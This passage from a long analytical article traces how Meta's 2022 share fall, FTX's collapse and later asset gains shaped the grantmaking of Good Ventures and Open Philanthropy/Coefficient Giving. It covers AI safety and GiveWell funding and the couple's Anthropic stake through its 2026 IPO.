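The foundation's own accounts are much more precise but cover only part of the money. The table uses totals from ProPublica. The investment result is each year's change in net assets, excluding gifts, grants and costs.

| Year to June ($m) | Net assets at start | Gifts received | Investment result | Grants and costs | Net assets at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
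| 2022 | 4,279 | 170 | −198 | 406 | 3,846 |
| 2023 | 3,846 | 1,911 | 314 | 423 | 5,648 |
| 2024 | 5,648 | 801 | 1,688 | 377 | 7,760 |

In the year to June 2022, the foundation's investments lost less than 5 per cent of its opening net assets. Meta's stock fell 54 per cent over the same period, and the S&P 500 fell 12 per cent. A foundation with much of its money in Meta could not have lost so little.

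Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 records $2.01 billion from sales of publicly traded securities and no Meta shares at the end of the year. If the foundation sold the whole $1.907 billion gift it received that June, only about $105 million came from other sales, so it cannot have owned much Meta stock directly when the year began.

That makes the rest of the fortune look more concentrated. The foundation held about 22 per cent of a $20 billion total. If it lost a tenth of its value in the first half of 2022, the rest must have lost about 48 per cent for available assets to fall by 40 per cent. Meta fell 52 per cent in those six months, Asana 76 per cent and the S&P 500 21 per cent. The wealth the couple had not yet given to the foundation therefore fell about as much as Meta stock did, or as much as a mixture of Asana and safer assets would have.

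The foundation's assets almost doubled between June 2022 and June 2024, but this is a poor measure of the recovery because $2.7 billion of the money that came in was gifts and $2.0 billion was investment gains. Moskovitz's gifts to the foundation leave total available assets about the same, since the total already included that money.

### The $1.9 billion transfer

The securities Moskovitz gave in June 2023 were probably Meta stock, judging by their low tax cost. If they were all Meta shares, he gave about 6.8 million, based on a mid-June price of about $280. That is 7 per cent of the 95.4 million shares he reported in 2014. At the end-of-2022 price, a gift of the same value would have taken 15.8 million shares.

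The foundation could pay its grants before this gift arrived by drawing on investments it already had. It received only about $175 million between July 2021 and mid-June 2023, while it disbursed about $680 million for charity over the two fiscal years. Moskovitz therefore did not have to give or sell a large block of Meta stock near its low to fund the grants, although he may have sold shares for other reasons. Neither the return nor Berger's review explains why the big gift came when it did.

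After the sale, the foundation held no Meta shares but still owned other technology stocks. Good Ventures Foundation listed $2.41 billion of company shares in June 2023. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips, made up 46 per cent of this. All five stood to gain from spending on AI. The Nvidia shares were worth $278 million, and Nvidia's price almost tripled over the next year. If the foundation kept them, it gained roughly $530 million on them, nearly a third of its investment result for the year to June 2024.

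The foundation also had $2.34 billion in other investments, including $847 million in private equity, $438 million in private credit, $353 million in hedge funds and $173 million in venture capital. These holdings help explain why its results were steadier than the stock market's in the first two years. They also make an index fund only a rough stand-in for the couple's other assets in the portfolio tests.

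### What selling after a fall gives up

Selling shares after a fall reduces the loss from a further fall but also gives up part of any recovery. Before grants, the 60/40 portfolio was worth 54 at the end of 2022, with 21 of that in Meta. If Meta had then halved again while the index stayed flat, an owner who had kept every Meta share would have lost 20 per cent of the portfolio, compared with 10 per cent for an owner who had just moved half of them into the index. Meta tripled instead, so by the end of 2023 the owner who kept every share had 103 and the one who moved half had 85.

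The owner who sold nothing also ended up as dependent on Meta as before. Meta fell from 60 to 40 per cent of the portfolio, then rose to 61 per cent in the rebound. If the owner had sold half the Meta shares, it would have ended at 37 per cent. In March 2024 Meta's share price was higher than at the end of 2021, yet Berger reported that the donors were less exposed to the company. This was possible only because Moskovitz had sold or given away shares.

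The June 2023 gift is the only large disposal that can be priced from public records. From then to the end of the year, Meta rose about 26 per cent and the S&P 500 about 8 per cent. Moving $1.9 billion from Meta to an index fund would have cost about $350 million in missed gains, or less than 2 percentage points on a $20 billion total. The gap between the unsold 60/40 portfolio and Open Philanthropy's figure was 20 points. If sales explain most of that gap, Moskovitz must have made other sales, probably earlier and at much lower prices, that no public filing records.

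## 2023 to early 2024: what was funded, cut and delayed

Open Philanthropy's giving rose while its donors' assets fell. According to Karnofsky and Berger, it recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021. It recommended over $650 million in 2022 and over $750 million in 2023. If the donors had $20 billion at the end of 2021, that year's grants equalled 2 per cent of their assets, and the 2023 grants equalled about 7.5 per cent of what remained at the start of 2023.

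During the boom, Open Philanthropy had planned to raise its annual giving to about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion by 2025. Giving in 2022 fell short by about $150 million, the same amount Open Philanthropy had cut that July from its tentative allocation to GiveWell's charities. Its other giving totaled about $300 million, as planned, which was three times the 2021 amount. In May 2023, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

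Good Ventures funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, including $155 million for GiveWell's recommendations. Some of the other $175 million in Open Philanthropy's recommendations may have come from other donors. Lucinda Southworth, for example, helped pay for the $150 million Regranting Challenge. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives no total for 2024.

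### Grants for AI safety

AI safety funding was not part of the growth, at least in the public grants database. The database lists each grant's full value under its award date, even if the grantee will spend the money over several years. The yearly counts below also differ in what they include.

| Year | AI safety grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82m | AI risk grants, as reported by Inside Philanthropy |
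| 2022 | $72m | Database entries of $28,000 or more under "potential risks from advanced AI" |
| 2023 | $46m | Grants aimed at risks from advanced AI, leaving out money passed to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $64m | An estimate published with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |

A few large awards account for much of the change in the yearly totals. The $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology was probably almost half of the 2021 total. Three awards made up more than half of the 2022 total: $14.5 million for a group of projects on deep learning, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $10.7 million to Redwood Research. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and found a rise of $9 million a year, but the line explained only 40 per cent of the variation.

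Funding for technical research seems to have fallen more steeply. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* started with the database's AI entries and excluded grants for policy and for evaluations, which test what AI models can do. The remaining grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent in two years. The analysis took a few hours and sorted most grants by title alone. Its 2022 figure includes training programmes and other fieldbuilding, which may be why it far exceeds the $25 million that Cotra, who ran the technical grants, estimated for research that year.

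The 2024 projection also looks too low. Berger put that year's commitments to technical research at about $50 million, roughly half of it for benchmarks of AI agents' abilities. The remaining $25 million or so is 60 per cent below the analysis's figure for 2022. Coefficient Giving's later total for 2024, $168 million, is much higher because it also includes security and fieldbuilding.

Berger thought the 2024 pace had been too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice how progress in AI was making such research more useful. He didn't mention a lack of money. The staffing figures in his review of 2023 fit his account of the hiring problem. Grants against catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff had only doubled,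 so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. Open Philanthropy spent 2023 recruiting, and its grants in this portfolio hardly grew.

Other funders may not have made up the difference. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the databases of several large funders and adjusted for inflation. A reader found from this data that longtermist grants fell 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and global health grants fell 9 per cent. The compiler later added donors and unpublished grants that the databases had missed, and withdrew the conclusion that overall funding was shrinking.

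### Dividing the money again

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began a review of how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between global health and catastrophic risks. Until then, global health had received about 70 per cent of all grants. Longtermist teams could now use more money, but the donors had less to give. Berger described three developments that favoured spending on catastrophic risks.

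Falling assets were one reason the split of funding shifted from health towards catastrophic risks. More health grants sit close to the bar for funding, so a higher bar removes more of them. Open Philanthropy's own assumptions about diminishing returns give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the whole health portfolio behaved like GiveWell's charities (η of 0.375) and the whole catastrophic risk portfolio had logarithmic returns (η of 1). If the total budget fell by a third and the value of the last dollar spent rose by the same proportion in both portfolios, health would lose 40 per cent of its funding and catastrophic risks 17 per cent. A split of 70 to 30 would become 63 to 37. The true shift would be smaller, because the health portfolio also includes research and advocacy.

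FTX's collapse mattered more for the value of catastrophic risk grants. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to this area, a forecast Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, that more than doubled the value of the next dollar. Much of this increase only reversed an earlier mistake, since Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar for grants when FTX's money seemed secure.

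The surge of public interest in AI was harder to weigh. More people were paying attention to the risks, but Berger saw little new philanthropic money. New laws, summits and government safety institutes made progress on policy look more achievable. Berger had also come to think AI would change the world more than he had expected, although some colleagues had already thought so and changed their minds less.

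Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar it had set for catastrophic risk grants after FTX collapsed, and to try to double its spending in that portfolio over the next few years. It could do both only if the supply of good projects grew. Berger estimated that the number of fundable projects above the bar had been growing by about 50 per cent a year, a rate that would more than double it in two years, but he saw early signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which. It planned to revisit the split before the end of 2026.

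### GiveWell's $100 million a year

GiveWell's charities took most of the cut in health funding. In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen committed $300 million to them over three years. At $100 million a year, that was 71 per cent less than in 2022 and 80 per cent less than the $500 million Open Philanthropy had once tentatively planned for 2023. It matched the amount given in 2020, before the boom. But Open Philanthropy planned to maintain or increase spending on its own health and animal welfare programmes, and launched new ones in health research, public health policy and innovation.

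Open Philanthropy could cut its funding to GiveWell more easily because GiveWell was raising more from other donors. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Open Philanthropy, compared with about $117 million five years earlier. Berger and Oehlsen guessed, with a wide margin of error, that GiveWell's weakest grants would be up to 30 per cent less cost-effective than Open Philanthropy's new bar required.

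Open Philanthropy gave the $300 million anyway because it was unsure the gap was real, felt an obligation to GiveWell and the charities it supports, and wanted to give them time to plan. It warned that this could be its last large commitment to GiveWell's recommendations if the gap proved real and lasting.

GiveWell estimates that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000. At that price, $250 million less in funding a year would mean about 50,000 more deaths a year. The actual effect should be smaller, because other donors may fill part of the gap and the last programmes GiveWell funds cost more per life saved than its best ones. Open Philanthropy also expected to do more good with the money elsewhere. Total giving rose in 2023 despite this very large loss for one group of beneficiaries.

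Meta's shares were probably the largest single influence on the reduction for 2022 and one of several on the 2023 cut. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a post about smaller funds, attributes the end of the $500 million plan partly to FTX, but FTX can't have caused the 2022 reduction, which Open Philanthropy announced four months before FTX collapsed. The donors' losses contributed to the 2023 cut, as did better health grants, which had raised the global health bar, and FTX, which made catastrophic risk grants look more valuable.

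### Six months lost on lead

Uncertainty about budgets also delayed work that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, such as reducing lead exposure. About half of all children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels above the point at which the World Health Organization recommends action. Open Philanthropy had considered working on the problem since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but it made only three lead grants over the next two and a half years.

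Open Philanthropy at first held back from funding work on lead because GiveWell was already making grants on it. Then James Snowden, who had led GiveWell's work on lead, moved to Open Philanthropy in July 2022, and staff spent nine months studying lead's health effects and comparing it with other public health problems. They were about to advertise for a programme officer in March 2023 when the allocation review delayed them for another six months.

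Berger wrote that each decision had seemed reasonable but that the delay as a whole was a mistake. He thought Open Philanthropy should have started sooner, even at the risk of having to cut back later. Meta and FTX both prompted the review that led to the last six months of delay. The first two years had more to do with Open Philanthropy's caution.

### Wytham Abbey and the case for some regret

Open Philanthropy reversed its support for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, mainly because of FTX. Open Philanthropy had helped the charity Effective Ventures buy the house for conferences and retreats on catastrophic risks, and its database lists a grant of $23.2 million for an event venue. Staff considered the proposal when FTX was promising huge sums and money seemed plentiful. The two organisations agreed in advance that Effective Ventures would sell the house if it proved not to be worth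 its cost.

After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding, and by March 2024 Open Philanthropy had asked for it to be sold. Effective Ventures would keep the proceeds for its running costs and other projects, so the sale would recover some of the money for charitable use.

Berger did not think that a grant falling below a later bar was a serious problem in itself. If none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected money halves, he argued, "you weren't spending aggressively enough before". The arithmetic of logarithmic returns supports his argument, because a funder whose money halves has to double its bar, and half of its old spending then falls below it. To avoid this, the funder would have had to use the higher bar from the start and turn down good projects that it could easily have afforded if the money had lasted.

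But the argument only excuses a funder whose forecast was reasonable at the time. Open Philanthropy could have given more weight to the chance that a young cryptocurrency fortune would disappear, which would have raised its funding bar before the collapse. Berger also did not use the argument to defend the Abbey purchase as a whole. He regretted not objecting to it when he was co-chief executive, because critics made the "effective altruist castle" a symbol of hypocrisy and harmed the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it.

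### Grantees and smaller funds

Some organisations lost Open Philanthropy's support altogether. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023 and later recommended an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations. It gave no reason in its description of the grant. Weak results are not an obvious explanation, because the centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which Berger listed among the year's successes. A shortage of money is not an obvious explanation either, because Open Philanthropy wanted to double the portfolio that the grant came from. Exit grants also predate the stock losses. Open Philanthropy had turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation in late 2021, near the top of the market.

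Other grantees found it harder to grow. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, spent 23 per cent of its budget on AI. It reported that raising money was harder in 2023 and that funding gaps were the main limit on its impact. But it hired 14 people that year, expected revenue of $11.7 million against spending of $11.4 million, and needed only several hundred thousand dollars more for its 2024 plans. Either higher funding bars or the loss of FTX money could have caused a shortage of that size.

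The Long-Term Future Fund was more exposed because it pays for many individual researchers and small projects. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. That year the fund was unusually short of cash when its applications were unusually strong. One of its managers guessed that $100 right away was as useful as $140 three months later.

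Open Philanthropy offered to match outside donations to the fund two to one, partly to make the fund less reliant on it. The shortage therefore looks more like the result of a deliberate change in who paid, made at a bad time, than a direct result of Meta's share price. FTX's giving had also contributed to the earlier abundance by leaving Open Philanthropy with more to spare for small funds. Most of the fund's other money came from individual donors, some of whom had probably lost money on technology shares or cryptocurrency.

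## Mid-2024 to December 2026: more donors, faster spending and a stake in Anthropic

In June 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, though its donors' assets were recovering and it could easily afford the work. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term, but it expected to keep increasing its giving elsewhere through Open Philanthropy. Berger, who passed on the news, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise.

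Good Ventures published no list of the fields it was leaving. Berger named one field it did not plan to fund, research on whether digital minds could matter morally. A commenter added wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. Some of the fields it left were in AI. The budget for farm animal welfare stayed the same, so money that had gone to shrimp could go to hens or pigs.

### A shortage of conviction

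Good Ventures wanted fewer strategies, and only ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for any grant that would take up the donors' attention. This bar was separate from the 2000x cost-effectiveness bar for global health, so a grant could do more than enough good per dollar and still fail because Tuna and Moskovitz did not want to stand behind it.

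One reader asked why digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying they did not believe in the work. Moskovitz's account partly supports that reading. He said that almost every cause area took some of his energy, and that he found this harder where he lacked conviction. National politics made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in that work. He had thought for a long time about funding work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and was still not persuaded. He also described criticism from effective altruists, in private messages and public comments, as one of the burdens.

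Meta's share price had no visible part in these decisions. Holding only index funds would not have prevented them, because Good Ventures' grantees would still have depended on what two people wanted to support. Having many donors doesn't remove the risk from share prices either, as GiveWell found in 2022.

Berger wrote that so much reliance on one funder, especially for work on catastrophic risks, "represents a structural risk". He thought other funders would bring money and also save Good Ventures some of the time and energy its outsized role took.

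### Had Open Philanthropy kept other funders away?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, blamed Open Philanthropy for much of this concentration. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a service meant to help funders besides Jaan Tallinn distribute money. He had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and running costs, not for the grants themselves. It declined and, by his account, discouraged him several times from working on the projects at all.

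Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would hardly be an independent source of funding. Habryka agreed that the refusal was not a crazy decision. He said the discouragement had mattered more, and that most of it had come in casual conversations with staff, which makes it hard for others to check.

Moskovitz did not dispute the complaint. He also wanted more funders, regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility for it. When FTX arrived, he had felt that the field was moving towards having several large donors, but after its collapse he no longer believed that "tomorrow, there will be more of us". He disagreed, however, that nobody else would fund the areas Good Ventures was leaving, because Berger and his colleagues were already talking to possible donors.

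In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its position. It was again open to grants on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas case by case. Open Philanthropy described the practical change as modest, since it could already take many such proposals to other donors.

### More donors, and much larger totals

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving the following month, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It divided its work into funds for particular causes and invited people who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to join them. The team that works with outside donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

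| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | – | over $1bn | $2bn expected |
| Donors other than Good Ventures | – | over $200m | – |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100m | about $100m | $1bn committed |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |

Berger reported that total giving rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025 and that money from other donors more than doubled. The growth rate suggests a 2024 total of about $670 million, less than the $750 million or more given in 2023, though rounding or a change in what the organisation counts could explain the difference. Good Ventures still supplied roughly 80 per cent of the money.

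Outside donors seem to have given less to AI safety than to other causes. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from them for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. Forbes names two shared funds of over $100 million, one for lead exposure and one for economic growth and housing. The couple's share of AI safety funding in 2025 was therefore probably closer to 72 per cent, Coefficient's entire share, than to the 58 per cent it would have been if outside money had been spread evenly across causes. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy publicly asked more funders to enter the field and "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

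In September Smith reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but the commitments for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell come to at least $2.15 billion, not counting anything for farm animals, housing or science. The $2 billion may include only what grantees receive within the year, or it may be too low.

Large commitments explain much of the rise in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Because these sums cover several years, annual spending will rise less steeply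 than the totals in the table.

Staff time is still the main limit on this work, as it was in 2023. Coefficient now requires only one person besides the investigator to approve most AI and biosecurity grants. Twelve days after the first conversation, it agreed to give $10 million towards a mathematicians' institute for AI safety. As late as March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers might spend their time creating new organisations instead.

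### Why the global health bar came back down

By December 2025, Good Ventures' available assets had risen roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). If assets at the end of 2023 were 75 per cent of their end-of-2021 level, they had reached about 112 per cent of that level by December 2025. The donors had more than recovered from 2022, at least before inflation.

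Coefficient at first lowered its bar only slightly, from 2100x to about 2000x. Under logarithmic returns, 50 per cent more money would have lowered it to 1400x. But Coefficient had kept finding better grants in new areas, including lead exposure and economic growth, and these took up much of the extra money.

Coefficient also changed its mind about GiveWell. In 2025 each organisation estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's, but Coefficient's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Giving both views equal weight, Coefficient raised the factor it used to convert GiveWell's scores from 1.18 to 1.6. It also now thought that 77 per cent of the benefits of GiveWell's grants came through health, up from 50, and it values health a quarter more highly than GiveWell does:

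(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) ÷ (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5) ≈ 1.44

The revision made GiveWell's grants look 44 per cent better. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had cut GiveWell's allocation because it thought the weakest grants might fall up to 30 per cent short of the new bar. A 44 per cent increase would just close a 30 per cent gap (0.7 × 1.44 ≈ 1). Coefficient now thinks the old factor was probably too small, so a questionable conversion between units contributed to the cut, along with Meta's share price.

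GiveWell had also raised less from other donors than Open Philanthropy had expected when it decided on the cut. They gave $307 million in 2024, 27 per cent below the forecast of $421 million.

On 23 July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion and halved the global health bar to about 1000x. It called the increase a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons:

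- Coefficient expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. This was the most important reason. If more funders will soon compete for the same programmes, a dollar does more good before they arrive, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums.
- AI might soon transform the economy. If that went well, the world would be much richer and have less need for aid, which favours spending a fixed health budget early.
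- Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient now deferred to that wish more.

Expected gains in asset values influenced this decision more than past gains did. Coefficient wrote that its forecast had shifted within months because much of the future money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. Shares in AI companies fit the description, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

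Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) bases the forecast on three uncertain numbers: what the assets will be worth, what share of them will go to philanthropy soon, and what share of that will go to global health. These are multiplied together, so if each is half the estimate, only an eighth of the money arrives. Coefficient thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. It wanted Good Ventures to spend first because Good Ventures could sell assets now and the prospective donors could not.

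GiveWell's charities gained most for the same reason they had lost most in 2022 and 2023. With the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy used for them, halving the bar means a little over six times as much funding, compared with twice as much for research and advocacy, which have an η of 1. GiveWell's allocation rose almost sixfold, although strictly the formula applies to all donors' combined funding. By August Coefficient Giving had announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It reported that Good Ventures paid $212 million of this and GiveWell the rest.

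The surge probably makes Coefficient more dependent on Good Ventures in the short run, although both want it to become less so. If Coefficient gives $2 billion in 2026 and other donors again provide $200 million, Good Ventures will supply 90 per cent of the money, up from about 80 per cent. A $22.5 billion fortune earning 7 per cent a year could support $1.8 billion in annual grants for about 31 years. By that rough measure, the couple have reached the pace needed to give everything away in their lifetimes.

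### The Meta and Asana holdings

The $22.5 billion figure for December 2025 assumes, as before, that available assets were $20 billion at the end of 2021, then fell to 75 per cent of that and rose by half. A month earlier, Forbes had independently estimated that the couple had $11 billion in personal wealth and about $10 billion in the foundation, plus an unstated amount in donor-advised funds. The two totals are close, given how rough they are.

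Meta was worth $1.6 trillion in November 2025 and Asana $3 billion, according to Coacci. Meta had about 2.5 billion shares, so each was worth about $640. That was 80 per cent above the price at the end of 2023 and far above the 2021 peak of $381.

Asana's share price never recovered. Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and stayed on as chair. If he still owned about half the company, as he did after his purchase in September 2022, his stake was worth about $1.5 billion, or 7 per cent of the $21 billion fortune that Forbes estimated. He had owned fewer shares at the 2021 peak, but they were worth $10.9 billion. Losing the whole stake would now cost the couple less than one year of grants at the 2026 rate.

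The same figures put an upper limit on how much Meta stock Moskovitz could still own. After subtracting $1.5 billion for Asana, Forbes's estimate leaves $9.5 billion of personal wealth. Even if all of that was Meta stock, he had about 15 million shares, less than a sixth of the 95.4 million he reported in 2014. The foundation held no Meta shares in June 2023, so unless it has bought some since, Meta could make up at most 45 per cent of the total. Forbes also had to guess how many Meta shares he had kept, which weakens this calculation, but the result is consistent with Berger's account of gradual sales.

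### The stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and sat in on board meetings as a non-voting observer. The couple have not published how much they invested. Longterm Wiki estimates $20 million to $50 million, for 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the company, but gives no sources. It also dates the transfer of the shares to a nonprofit to November 2025, when the press reported it, but the transfer took place in early 2025.

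Tuna told Forbes that they moved the stake to put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $350 billion by January 2026, so the estimate implies a stake of 0.14 to 0.8 per cent, depending on which valuation Forbes used.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the day at around $97 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). By the next afternoon, as technology stocks fell generally, they were at $85, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. At that price, a stake of 0.14 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $1.6 billion to $8.9 billion. This range doesn't account for the new shares Anthropic has issued since early 2025. The New York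 Times reported only that the stake was worth billions.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Early investors often accept similar restrictions, but it is unclear whether the couple's nonprofit did. If it did, the money will arrive too late for the 2026 grants and the amount will depend on the share price in 2027. The shares fell 12 per cent between their first close and the following afternoon.

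The couple and Coefficient Giving have not made clear publicly whether this stake is among the assets that fund Coefficient's grants. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, according to the Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coefficient attributes its plans partly to expected giving from Good Ventures but doesn't list what Good Ventures expects to sell. Of the kinds of nonprofit the couple use, only a private foundation would have to list the shares publicly.

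Circumstantial evidence suggests that at least some of the money will go through Coefficient. The couple intend it for philanthropy, and they make almost all their grants on Coefficient's advice. If the stake counts and is worth close to $8.9 billion, it would be more than a quarter of the total, assuming their other assets have not changed much since December 2025. The couple would then depend heavily on one technology company again, after years of selling Meta stock.

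### Paying for AI safety with an AI company's shares

Organisations that check AI companies may find it awkward to depend on money from one of them. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported this concern about the donations that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised. Critics warned that donors might avoid funding groups that threaten Anthropic's value, and that the public might stop trusting groups that take the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives for this reason.

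Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". An accusation from an applicant Coefficient didn't fund is weak evidence of its motive, but its ties to Anthropic do go beyond the couple's shares. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Divesh Makan sits on the board of Good Ventures, and his firm, Iconiq, has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion.

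Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The couple's main answer is the transfer, which Levine explained keeps Moskovitz and Tuna from profiting personally when the shares are sold. The transfer doesn't address the other half of the concern if the nonprofit pays for AI safety grants, because grantees would then have larger budgets whenever Anthropic did well.

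In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a rule that would avoid this problem. Any equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bednets, so profits from an AI company would pay for work that has no role in judging that company. The rule applies only to investments that Coefficient recommends from now on, which excludes the shares the couple bought in 2021.

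Moskovitz has also criticised the company in public. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times on the day of the flotation, and he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. A slowdown would probably lower the value of the shares he had given away, so the statement is some evidence that the stake has not stopped him from criticising Anthropic, though it does not show which safety groups the proceeds will support.

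## Whether keeping founder's shares was a mistake

In 2014, two years after Facebook went public, Moskovitz still had 71 per cent of his original shares. He kept enough of them that the stock's fall in 2022 cut deeply into the money available for grants. Keeping the shares looks brilliant or foolish depending on the year they are valued, so a fair judgement has to rest on what he could have known at the time.

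### A billion dollars of Facebook stock

$1 billion bought 26.3 million shares at Facebook's May 2012 IPO price of $38. The table compares the value of those shares with that of $1 billion invested in an S&P 500 fund that reinvests its dividends, before tax and fees. It leaves out the small dividends Meta has paid since 2024.

| End of year | Meta share price | $1bn of Facebook stock | $1bn in the S&P 500 |
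|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $336 | $8.8bn | $4.4bn |
| 2022 | $120 | $3.2bn | $3.6bn |
| 2025 | $660 | $17.4bn | $6.7bn |

The owner of the Facebook stock had twice as much as the index investor at the end of 2021, slightly less than the index investor a year later, and 2.6 times as much at the end of 2025. The stock was behind in 2022 only if dividends are counted, because without them the index would have turned $1 billion into $2.9 billion. The shares also lost nearly half their value within months of the flotation and didn't regain the flotation price until August 2013, according to Statista.

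The stock's long-run return paid for a good part of the giving. If the $1.9 billion of securities that Moskovitz gave the foundation in June 2023 was all Meta stock, those shares were worth about $260 million when the company went public. The same sum in an index fund would have grown to about $1.1 billion by the time of the gift. Keeping the Meta shares would then have added about $800 million to the gift, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy recommended in grants that year.

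Nobody could have counted on this in 2012. Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and that 4 per cent of companies produced the whole market's net gain. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) uses these figures to warn donors who hold a single stock. The figures overstate the danger for Facebook because it was already large and profitable in 2012, while Bessembinder's sample includes thousands of tiny companies.

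The volatility of large companies' shares is a better guide. Michael Dickens (2022), in *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset*, measured the yearly volatility (standard deviation) of American stocks from 1960 to 2015. It averaged 27 per cent for the largest 1 per cent of companies and 40 per cent for the next 9 per cent, against about 16 per cent for the market. Facebook's was 38.8 per cent from its flotation to June 2022, according to MyPlanIQ, an investment data site. The average stock has roughly the same expected return as the market, so an investor with no special insight should have expected Facebook to return roughly as much as the market, with more than twice the volatility.

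### Why a donor might accept more risk than a household

Losing half its money hurts a household more than gaining the same amount would help it. A small donor to a large cause has less reason to avoid risk, because doubling a $10,000 gift to a charity that spends $100 million a year does almost exactly twice the good. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) starts from this intuition and finds a flaw in it, but still concludes that altruists should favour risky assets, because shares have historically returned so much more than safe investments.

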